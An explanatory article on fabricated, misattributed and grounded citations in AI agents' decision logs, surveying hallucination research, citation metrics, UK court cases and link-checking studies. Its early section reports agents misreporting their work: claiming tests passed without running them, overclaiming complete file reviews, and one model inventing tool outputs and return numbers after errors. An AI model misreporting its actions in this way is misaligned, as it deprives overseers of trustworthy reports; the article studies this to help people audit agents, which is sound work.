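# Fabricated, unverified and grounded citations in AI agents' decision logs

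## What does it mean for an agent's log to cite a source?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools such as search, file readers or payment systems. The model only produces text. When some of that text is a request, for example to search the web or open a file, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Each such request is a *tool call*. Companies use agents to screen suppliers, answer customers and review code, and many keep a *decision log*, the saved record of a decision together with the agent's own account of its reasons and sources. A citation in a decision log, like any other, names a source and implies that the agent consulted it and that it supports the statement beside it.

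What a citation in an agent's log means depends partly on where the agent's words came from. Training text is the large collection from which developers built the model, before the task began. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings rather than storing the collection as a library. From these settings the model can reproduce many facts, names and titles, but it can also produce names and titles that merely resemble real ones. Retrieved text reaches the model during the task, through a tool call, from a particular place at a particular time. (*Retrieval* means finding documents or passages that match a query and passing them to the model.) A statement that the model produces from training may well be correct, but it may also be out of date, and it leaves no event that somebody could check later, whereas a retrieval can be checked if the software keeps a record of it.

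An agent may also retrieve only part of a source. A web search usually returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a *snippet*, which is a few lines that the search engine took from the page or wrote about it. A *fetched page* is the content the agent receives when it requests the address itself, or as much of that content as the tool passes on. A model can write a flawless reference from a title, an address and a thirty-word snippet, even though it has received almost none of the document.

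### The software's record and the agent's account

The software that runs an agent's tool calls can record each call and its result in an *execution trace*. The agent writes its own account of what it did, which may be in the same file as the trace. People who review an agent's work often read only the account.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the traces of their actions in 5,851 sessions of real developers working with coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the trace. Claims that match nothing in the trace are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session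 in which it had read files and searched the text of the tests but had never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, when its calls had only inspected existing material.

The same researchers compared the reports with the agents' stated plans. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). So an agent may write "I checked the register" only because it had planned to check it. All the sessions involved coding, and the data do not show why this happens.

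An agent's statement that it consulted a source cannot prove that it did. A model writes "I consulted the company register" as it writes everything else, by continuing the text before it, and it can do so whether or not it called the register. The sentence is evidence only to the extent that it appears more often when the model did call the register than when it did not.

How much more often? Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, give figures from which one can work out a limit. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final response with the transcript of tool calls. The files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once, and the researchers neither broke any tools nor put the agents under pressure. A file counted as touched if a tool had returned a single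 line unique to it; a filename or path was not enough. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774 they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they did not disclose the gap. (An AI model classified the wording of the responses; the coverage figures came from the transcripts alone.)

That leaves 366 runs in which the agent touched every file. Suppose, generously, that the agent claimed a complete review in all of them. Then

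$$P(\text{every file touched} \mid \text{agent claims a complete review}) \le \frac{366}{366+409} \approx 0.47.$$

Across these models and tasks, a reader who relied on the claim alone would have been wrong to believe it more often than not. The share, 47% here, differs between models and would differ for other kinds of work. But a reader who has only the agent's account can't tell in which runs the claim is true.

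Detail does not do much to show that a log entry is true either. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, describes an Amazon return task in which the model GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into authentication errors and then reported success, with invented tool outputs and return identifiers. A model can produce a return number as easily as any other string of characters, even though it looks like something that only the shop's computers could issue. Readers therefore need to know which program wrote each line of a log. Some systems show this by attaching a *receipt*, a signed record of a tool call that comes from the software that ran the call and not from the model.

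It is hard to say how much of this trouble concerns citations. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 679 reports (10.3%) of agents misrepresenting their actions and only 52 (0.8%) of agents misrepresenting the information they cite. Users can report only the failures they notice, however. A developer who opens a file will see that an edit is missing but will notice a false reference only by looking it up, so the low figure is weak evidence that false references are rare.

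### Cited, accessed, independently confirmed

Three relations between an agent and its evidence need separate names, because none of them guarantees another.

A *claim* is a single statement that someone can check against evidence. A source is *cited* when the decision log names it as evidence for a claim. A source is *accessed* when the trace shows that a tool delivered its content, or a stated part of it, to the agent. This test is close to the one Smyth and colleagues use for reading. It is deliberately modest and does not show that the content influenced the decision. A claim is *independently confirmed* when someone has checked it against evidence that comes from neither the agent nor the cited source.

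Two further terms describe what ties a citation to its source. A *binding* is a recorded link from the citation label to the exact record or passage it names. That passage *supports* the claim if it states or entails it. With these in hand, the four labels for a citation are short:

- *Fabricated*: the evidence shows that the source never existed, or that a claimed act of access never happened.
- *Misattributed*: the source is real but does not support the claim.
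- *Grounded*: the source exists, the agent accessed it, and it supports the claim.
- *Unverified*: nobody has shown the citation to be fabricated, but at least one required check is missing or inconclusive.

Agents invent acts as well as documents, so the word "fabricated" covers both. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a rule that a program can apply to detect invented acts. An act counts as invented if the agent's final answer asserts an action or result that depends on a tool, but the step logs contain no tool output at all. Empty answers, refusals and statements of intent do not count.

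"Unverified" describes the state of the evidence, and most citations start as unverified. Failing to find a document does not by itself show that it never existed. A grounded citation can still contain an error, because an agent can faithfully report a newspaper's mistake. A citation that passes one check and fails another needs a more detailed classification than four words allow.

### A constructed log entry

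The following entry is a constructed example with an imaginary supplier.

> Decision: approve Northmere Fittings as a supplier, with a credit limit of £40,000.
>
> Reasons: Northmere is an active company and has no overdue accounts (company register). It opened a second plant in March (regional newspaper article). Its auditors found no material weakness in its quality controls (audit report, page 12).
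>
> Checks: I reviewed all three sources.

The entry cites a company register but gives neither a company number nor a date. The agent may have looked up Northmere that morning, or it may have looked up another firm with a similar name. It may also have looked up nothing and written "active company" because most firms that apply to be suppliers are active.

A reader cannot even tell whether the newspaper article exists, because the log entry gives no title or address. If it does exist, the agent may have received only a snippet, and one that read "Northmere to open second plant in March" would show only that the opening was planned. Even if the full article matches the log exactly, it might just repeat Northmere's press release, in which case it would not independently confirm the company's claim.

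A model can cite "page 12" of the audit report, which looks precise, without having received that page. The download may have failed, or the tool may have cut the file off at page 10. The auditors may also have examined only the company's finances, not its quality controls.

This citation could receive any of the four labels, depending on what the checks find. If the auditors show from their files that they never wrote such a report, the citation is fabricated. If the report exists but no page deals with quality controls, it is misattributed. If the trace shows that the agent received page 12 and the page contains the finding, it is grounded, although the auditors could still be mistaken. If the buyer kept no trace, it is unverified, however confident the wording. The line "I reviewed all three sources" needs a separate check. If a complete trace shows that the agent never received the report,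 the agent fabricated its claim to have reviewed it, even though the report is real.

### An invented authority in a prosecutor's record

Some of the best-documented invented citations come from court cases, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look each one up. Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October 2026 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

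A case from the following week involves a document similar to a decision log. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported a judgment about the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales. A senior prosecutor had compiled the written record of a decision to continue a prosecution, and the record referred three times to a 2024 authority, *R v J*, that does not exist. The prosecutor said that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The claimant replied that the legal propositions in the record could not be found in that decision either, which would mean the correction replaced a fabricated citation with a misattributed one.

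The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome, because the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law. The claimant's counsel accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the court rejected the criticisms of the others. A claim can be sound even when the citation for it is false, so confirming the claim does not correct the citation. The record was written by a lawyer, not an agent, and the court did not explain how *R v J* got into it.

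In July the CPS had admitted putting fictitious cases produced by AI before the High Court in an extradition appeal. According to Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, two non-existent authorities passed from the CPS's first document into later submissions by junior counsel, and nobody spotted them when the court decided whether to let the appeal proceed. The later submissions only repeated the error, but a reader could easily have taken them for corroboration. Senior managers then reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer. The judge found that this error, too, had not affected the result.

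The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) involved a measurable loss. A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council, one of them with the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. The council's solicitor searched for the five cases, brought in another lawyer to help and wrote twice to the other side. A judge found that the conduct of the barrister and of the law centre that had instructed her had caused the council loss, and he ordered each of them to pay it £2,000. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the claim, and neither that judge nor the High Court panel that later reviewed the matter found that she had. Before the panel, she maintained that the underlying legal principles were sound. Her counsel compared the citations to a wrong label on a tin that contains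 the right product, but the panel said this "entirely misses the point".

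## What kinds of citation error has research already distinguished?

When the High Court considered the Crown Prosecution Service's citation of an invented case, the judges treated the case's non-existence and the soundness of the legal principles as separate matters. Researchers who study language models draw similar distinctions, usually under the heading of *hallucination*, meaning fluent text that has no basis in a source or in fact. Much of their vocabulary comes from work on summarising a news article in one sentence, a task that involves no citations.

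### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from different models and one from BBC journalists. Three annotators compared each summary with its article, marked any words that the article did not support, and sorted them into two types. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material from the article, and *extrinsic* if it adds something that a reader could not infer from the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that his main rival would probably be Sadiq Khan. A model that called Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error, since the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say that he had held it. Another model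 made an extrinsic error by changing Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel", which appears nowhere in the article.

An extrinsic addition, a detail that is not in the source article, can be true. For example, one model correctly dated an election to 2016, though the article didn't give the year. Annotators found hallucinations, a term that here includes true additions, in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries and 73.1% to 79.3% of the models'. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. They did check the models' extrinsic additions, and more than 90% were wrong.

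Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, kept the same two terms but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China, a summary that mentions Chinese trials contains an extrinsic one. The two sets of definitions usually agree, but they classify some errors differently. In the BBC study, for example, one model described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it. Under the later definition it is extrinsic, as long as nothing in the article rules it out.

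The meaning of "extrinsic hallucination" shifted again when people began asking models questions without giving them a document. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and an intrinsic one as inconsistent with the text in front of the model. An intrinsic hallucination can therefore be factually correct. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model correctly answers 1998, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, keeps the older meaning of "extrinsic", so two papers that report a rate of extrinsic hallucination may be measuring different things.

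None of these terms was designed for invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) classifies made-up web addresses as "factual fabrication", whether or not the claim beside them is true. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses "citation hallucination" only for references that match no scholarly record.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines successful attribution rather than failure. Its test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), has two conditions. The system must accompany a statement $s$ with an identified part $P$ (such as a paragraph) of a body of text. An ordinary reader must also be willing to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", read as of a particular time.

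The main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968). The paragraph doesn't contain the number 25, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the statement counts as supported by the source.

In conversation, a system might write only "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who was 25 and when. AIS therefore requires annotators to restore the full meaning before checking the claim. The Northmere log entry needs the same treatment because it gives no company number or date.

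The "ordinary reader" is an idealisation. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the statement passes only for a reader who knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times are for the cinema versions.

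AIS also deliberately excludes the quality of the source. If the Wikipedia paragraph gave the wrong year of birth, a wrong age calculated from it would still pass. The researchers expected people to measure source quality separately.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Human judgement of this kind is slow and expensive. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated it in a benchmark called ALCE. The system under test answers a question from a large collection of 100-word passages and cites up to three of them after each sentence. A separate model then judges *entailment*, that is, whether one text is enough to establish another. Write $\phi(X, s) = 1$ if the passages $X$, joined together, entail the sentence $s$, and $0$ if they do not. For a sentence $s_i$ with the set of cited passages $C_i$,

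$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1.$$

A single citation $c$ in $C_i$ is *irrelevant* if it does not support the sentence alone and the others can do without it:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average precision of its citations.

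Here is a constructed answer about the imaginary supplier. Passage A comes from the company register ("Northmere Fittings. Status: active"), B from a trade directory ("Northmere makes pipe fittings"), C from a council report ("Northmere employs 140 people") and D from the newspaper ("Northmere to open second plant in March").

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere is an active company that makes pipe fittings. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
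| It employs 140 people. | A, C | 1 | A: 0, C: 1 |
| It opened a second plant in March. | D | 0 | D: 0 |

In the first sentence neither passage is enough alone, but together they are, so both count. In the second, passage C does all the work and the register entry is irrelevant. The third sentence turns a plan into an event, and its only citation does not support it. The scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1+1+0}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1+1+0+1+0}{5} = 0.6.$$

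The precision formula is known to give no credit to a citation that supports part of a sentence when another citation supports all of it. Suppose the trade directory had read "Northmere, an active company, makes pipe fittings". It would then support the first sentence by itself, and the register, which supports only half of it, would score 0. Yet a careful buyer would rather keep the register. The human evaluation by Gao and colleagues gave credit for partial support. Measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the automatic scores agreed with human judgement substantially on recall (0.70) but only moderately on precision (0.53).

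The results are now dated. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, given five passages per question, reached a citation recall of 73.6% on a set of ambiguous factual questions. On open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, even the best systems left about half of their output without full support.

### Conflict and baseless information

ALCE counts failures of support but does not sort them. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, sorted them by hand. They studied *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software retrieves passages and places them in the model's input before it answers. Their collection holds 17,790 answers by six models, with every unsupported stretch of text marked as one of four types:

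- *Evident conflict*: the answer plainly contradicts the source. In the source, most of the 500 badly injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road; in the answer, a team airlifted them.
- *Subtle conflict*: the answer shifts the meaning. A reviewer wrote that it was hard to get a table because the restaurant is always crowded, and the model placed the restaurant "in a crowded area".
- *Evident baseless information*: the answer adds a plain fact that the source lacks. The data listed takeaway food, and the model offered takeaway and delivery.
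- *Subtle baseless information*: the answer adds an inferred detail or an opinion. The recipe called for onions, and the model wrote "cooked onions".

43.1% of the answers contained at least one such error, and baseless information was much more common than conflict. The annotators marked additions as errors even if they might be true, but also labelled those *implicit_true*, so users of the data can decide whether to count them. This label covers 13.5% of the marked passages.

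Later work suggests that the annotators missed many errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines revised labels for the same answers, which mark at least one error in each of 676 answers that the first annotators had passed as clean. In one, the source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Generalisations beyond the evidence are the largest group of newly marked errors (39%). Another 18% are inferences that the model stated as facts, much like the sentence about Northmere's plant.

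The type of error also affects how likely it is to be caught. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports that one automatic detector found 76% of the evident baseless text and 83% of the subtle kind, but only 16% of the evident conflicts and 18% of the subtle ones. The researchers guess that baseless text stands out because nothing in the source resembles it. A conflict often reuses the source's words and figures. If this holds for other detectors, a log entry that misstates a real register entry would be harder for software to catch than one that adds an invented detail.

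### Grounded, misgrounded and ungrounded answers

RAGTruth checks answers against the supplied passages. Lawyers need more than that, because a model can accurately report a case that is no longer good law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore scored legal research tools on two scales. The first records whether an answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal. The second applies only to correct answers and classifies their citations. An answer is *grounded* if its key statements make valid references to relevant legal documents, *misgrounded* if it cites a source that does not support the statement or does not apply, and *ungrounded* if it gives no citation for its key statements. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v.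 Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that does not support what it says. A correct answer without a citation is counted as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

The team registered 202 legal questions in advance so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts and 22 had a false premise. The team put the questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases, and legal experts marked every answer by hand. Another expert re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85.4% of them.

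LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about 33%. Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers (correct and grounded) to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI did so for about 20%, mostly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The tests ran from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis replaced its product soon afterwards, so these rates can't be used to judge today's tools.

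The distinction has remained more useful than the numbers. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. The advertisement was accurate only in the sense that the link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations.

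They judged citations only in correct answers, so they did not measure how often a wrong answer also misused its source. Their definition of "grounded" also does not require any evidence that the tool retrieved the document before answering. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) presents a newer scheme for legal work with five categories, including a case that does not exist, a case name joined to another case's reference, and a wrong page number. One citation can fall into several categories.

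### Errors along an agent's path

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation, or communication with other agents. For example, an agent that misreads its goal and draws up a plausible but unsound plan commits a reasoning hallucination before it has looked anything up.

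In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a finer scheme from recorded runs, with five categories and 14 subcategories. Several subcategories concern evidence, such as searching for the wrong thing, misrepresenting retrieved text in a summary, or failing to call a tool that the task requires. They labelled 693 runs, 443 of which contained a hallucination, and asked 13 models to find the responsible step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made a wrong final answer right. The best model found it in 41.1% of cases. For tool-use errors, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. These figures are probably low for agent runs in general, because the researchers removed every run on which four AI judges fully agreed.

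Under this definition, a run counts as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong. An agent that writes "active company" without checking the company register would therefore count as free of hallucination if the company happened to be active.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. They distinguish four kinds of failure: claims that depart from the sources, neglect of useful evidence, misreading of the user's request, and later steps that build on an earlier error. Only the first concerns citations directly. To check for it, an AI model compares each claim in the report with the documents cited for it. If those do not support the claim, the model searches everything else the agent retrieved. The claim is a *misattribution* if it finds support there and a *fabrication* if it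 does not.

Across six commercial and open agents, 10% to 15% of all claims were fabrications and 7% to 21% were misattributions, where the evidence is in a different document from the one cited. Salesforce's agent had a fairly low rate of fabrication (11%) but the highest rate of misattribution (21%), while OpenAI's had rates of 15% and 7%. To stress-test the agents, the researchers picked 75 tasks because two other agents had done badly on them and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer. Ordinary tasks should produce fewer errors.

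Zhan and colleagues use "fabricated" to describe claims rather than sources. If an agent cites a real newspaper article for something that appears neither in the article nor in any other retrieved page, they call the claim fabricated. In the vocabulary for decision logs, the citation is misattributed, because the article exists.

### One sentence under ten schemes

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) explain why such schemes diverge. Each depends on three choices that researchers often leave unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Suppose the input gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the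 input, while someone who studies factual questions might not, because it is true. Under the unified definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the stated choices. A claim whose truth is unknown does not count as a hallucination.

The Northmere log can serve as a test. In it, the agent wrote that the company "opened a second plant in March" and cited a newspaper article whose only text is "Northmere to open second plant in March". Suppose the plant did open in March, no other page the agent retrieved mentions the opening, and approving the supplier was the right decision.

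| Scheme | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination | It misrepresents material from the article |
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination | The article neither confirms nor rules out the opening |
| *HalluLens* | Intrinsic hallucination | The input does not support the claim |
| AIS (Rashkin and colleagues) | Not attributable | "According to the article, it opened" is false |
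| ALCE (Gao and colleagues) | Recall 0, precision 0 | The passage does not entail the sentence |
| RAGTruth (Niu and colleagues) | Probably subtle baseless information | An inferred detail, which happens to be true |
| Magesh and colleagues | Misgrounded, so hallucinated | The claim is correct but the citation does not support it |
| Unified definition (Liu and colleagues) | No hallucination | True in the world; unknown from the article alone |
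| AgentHallu (Liu and colleagues) | No hallucination | The final decision was right |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fabrication | No retrieved page supports the claim |

Some of these verdicts involve judgement. For example, the *HalluLens* entry follows the summary in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), where an intrinsic hallucination is a response that the supplied information does not support. The original wording is open to interpretation.

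Small changes in the facts would change the verdict under some schemes but not others. If the agent had also retrieved an announcement of the opening on Northmere's own website, Zhan and colleagues would change "fabrication" to "misattribution". If the opening had slipped to June, Magesh and colleagues would mark the claim incorrect, and the unified definition would count it as a hallucination if the real world was the standard. The result under AIS and ALCE would be the same in every case, since both compare the claim only with the cited passage. An error rate for an agent's log therefore means little unless the reader knows which scheme was used.

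### What an answer and a source cannot show

Most of these schemes need only an answer and something to compare it with, so they don't show whether the model had the cited passage when it wrote the answer. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT answered questions from its training alone, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence as a citation. On the ambiguous factual questions, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the same model had the passages in its input. The 26.7% came entirely from passages the model had never received, yet a sentence with such a citation scores the same as one the model wrote using the passage.

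This may not matter to a reader who only wants evidence for the claim, but it matters in a decision log, where a citation also implies that the agent consulted the source before it decided. AIS cannot test whether the agent did, since it requires only that the system supply a source. AgentHallu has a category for a missing tool call, but a correct final answer hides the error. Zhan and colleagues come closest, because they compare claims with the agent's recorded retrievals. But they had to reconstruct most of those records from what the companies' web pages displayed, and their scheme has no separate category for a page that the agent cited but never opened.

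Independent confirmation is missing because the researchers chose the questions and could establish the answers themselves. Magesh and colleagues had experts check each answer against the law, and AgentHallu compares final answers with known solutions. A company reading its purchasing agent's log has no known answers to compare it with. If the newspaper article merely repeated Northmere's press release, a log sentence that matched the article would still pass AIS and score full marks in ALCE.

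## Does the cited source exist?

Nobody can check whether a source supports a claim without first finding the source. The search usually has four steps:

1. Parse the reference, which means splitting it into title, authors, date and any identifier. An identifier may be a web address (URL), a PubMed number for a biomedical article, the volume and page of a court report, or a DOI, a permanent number that a registry links to a publication's current address.
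2. Resolve the identifier by sending it to the server or registry responsible for it.
3. If no record comes back, look elsewhere, for example in web archives, library catalogues, court databases and company registers.
4. Compare the record with the reference: title, authors and date.

A parsing mistake can make a real source look invented. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) measured how well software reads the reference lists in PDF files. A rule-based parser got 85.6% of author lists right, and a language model that reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. With the rule-based parser alone, about one search in seven starts from an incorrect author list.

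Comparing a reference's fields with the record found under its identifier catches references that use another source's identifier. *Who Checks the Citations?* gives the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The volume and page are real, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A checker that tested only whether the identifier resolved would have accepted the reference.

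The log entry about Northmere Fittings, with no company number, article title or publisher, gives a checker almost nothing to parse.

### Why "not found" does not mean "invented"

*Walters v. Benedict College* is a 2006 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. A legal brief cites it as 2006 WL 644442, its number in Westlaw, a subscription database. An agent running on GPT-5 looked the number up on CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and got a "not found" error. It then searched the web and found a filing in another federal case that uses the same citation. Google Scholar returned nothing, but the agent rightly treated the citation as genuine.

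A second document that repeats a citation is weak evidence by itself that the source exists, since lawyers copy citations without opening them, as junior counsel did in the Crown Prosecution Service's extradition appeal. The evidence here was better because the filing belongs to a case that began in 2014, years before lawyers could draft with ChatGPT, and the agent had also matched *Walters* to an entry in CourtListener's records of court proceedings.

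The brief comes from LePhantomCite, the benchmark that *Who Checks the Citations?* introduces. It has 1,000 excerpts, half with planted errors, taken from 245 appellate briefs dated 2012 to 2021, a period chosen to avoid AI-written text. It also has 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided, each checked by hand against Westlaw. Of the benchmark's 4,499 citations, 1,107 contain an error. The agents could search CourtListener and the web, and most had up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

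With tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found fewer errors (62.8%), but more of its flags were correct (76.1%). GPT-5 caught every citation to a non-existent case. That result probably overstates its ability, because the researchers built those citations from series of law reports that do not exist, whereas a language model tends to invent a case in a real series. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers.

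The test also included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 through other sources and left 33 unresolved because its searches were inconclusive. In a decision log, those unresolved citations would be unverified.

How much does a failed search prove? It depends on how complete the database is. Suppose it holds a fraction $c$ of all real sources of the relevant kind, and no invented ones. Then

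$$\frac{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{absent})} = \frac{P(\text{invented})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{1}{1-c}.$$

The researchers' first set of briefs contained 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, so $c$ is about 0.9 and a failed search multiplies the odds that a citation is invented by about ten. If one citation in a hundred is invented, those odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 10, so about ten out of eleven missing citations would still be real. If the register lacked only one real record in 10,000, the same failed search would raise the odds of invention to about 100 to 1, and a reviewer could reasonably write "fabricated".

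Software that checks academic references runs into the same problem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five such tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. RefChecker missed the fewest bad references, catching 32 of 33, but it also flagged 36 sound ones. The causes of these errors included incomplete databases and badly extracted text. People who check such flags by hand discard most of them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm 30 as hallucinated.

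A website may also block a program from downloading a page that exists. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, asked ten models with web search 11,200 real questions and tried to download every page they cited. They could download 231,105 of 396,670 pages, or 58.3%. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated access. A checker that treated every failed download as a fabricated citation would have flagged more than 165,000 addresses, many of which a person could have opened in a browser.

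### Dead links and the Wayback Machine

A dead link may point to a page that never existed or to one that has since disappeared, which archivists call *link rot*. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch, uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. The rule has three parts:

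- If the address returns an error or no answer, the link is *non-resolving*. The researchers made an exception for error 403 ("forbidden"), which usually means that the site blocks robots.
- If the link is non-resolving and the Wayback Machine holds a copy from any date, the link is *stale*.
- If the link is non-resolving and the archive holds no copy, the link is *hallucinated*.

They applied the rule to answers that ten models and agents had given to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The abstract reports 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and the paper does not explain the gap. The larger figure may be the total for all 23 systems in the original collection, 13 of which the researchers excluded. The rates below come from the smaller set.

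The rate of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. All ten systems are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. The table shows five of the ten systems. Its last column is a separate calculation, explained below.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated | Hallucinated if the archive holds 80% of real dead pages |
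|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invent 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with a simple search. But they tested only two such agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for simple search. The comparison shows that Google's agent performed badly, but it is little evidence about deep research agents in general.

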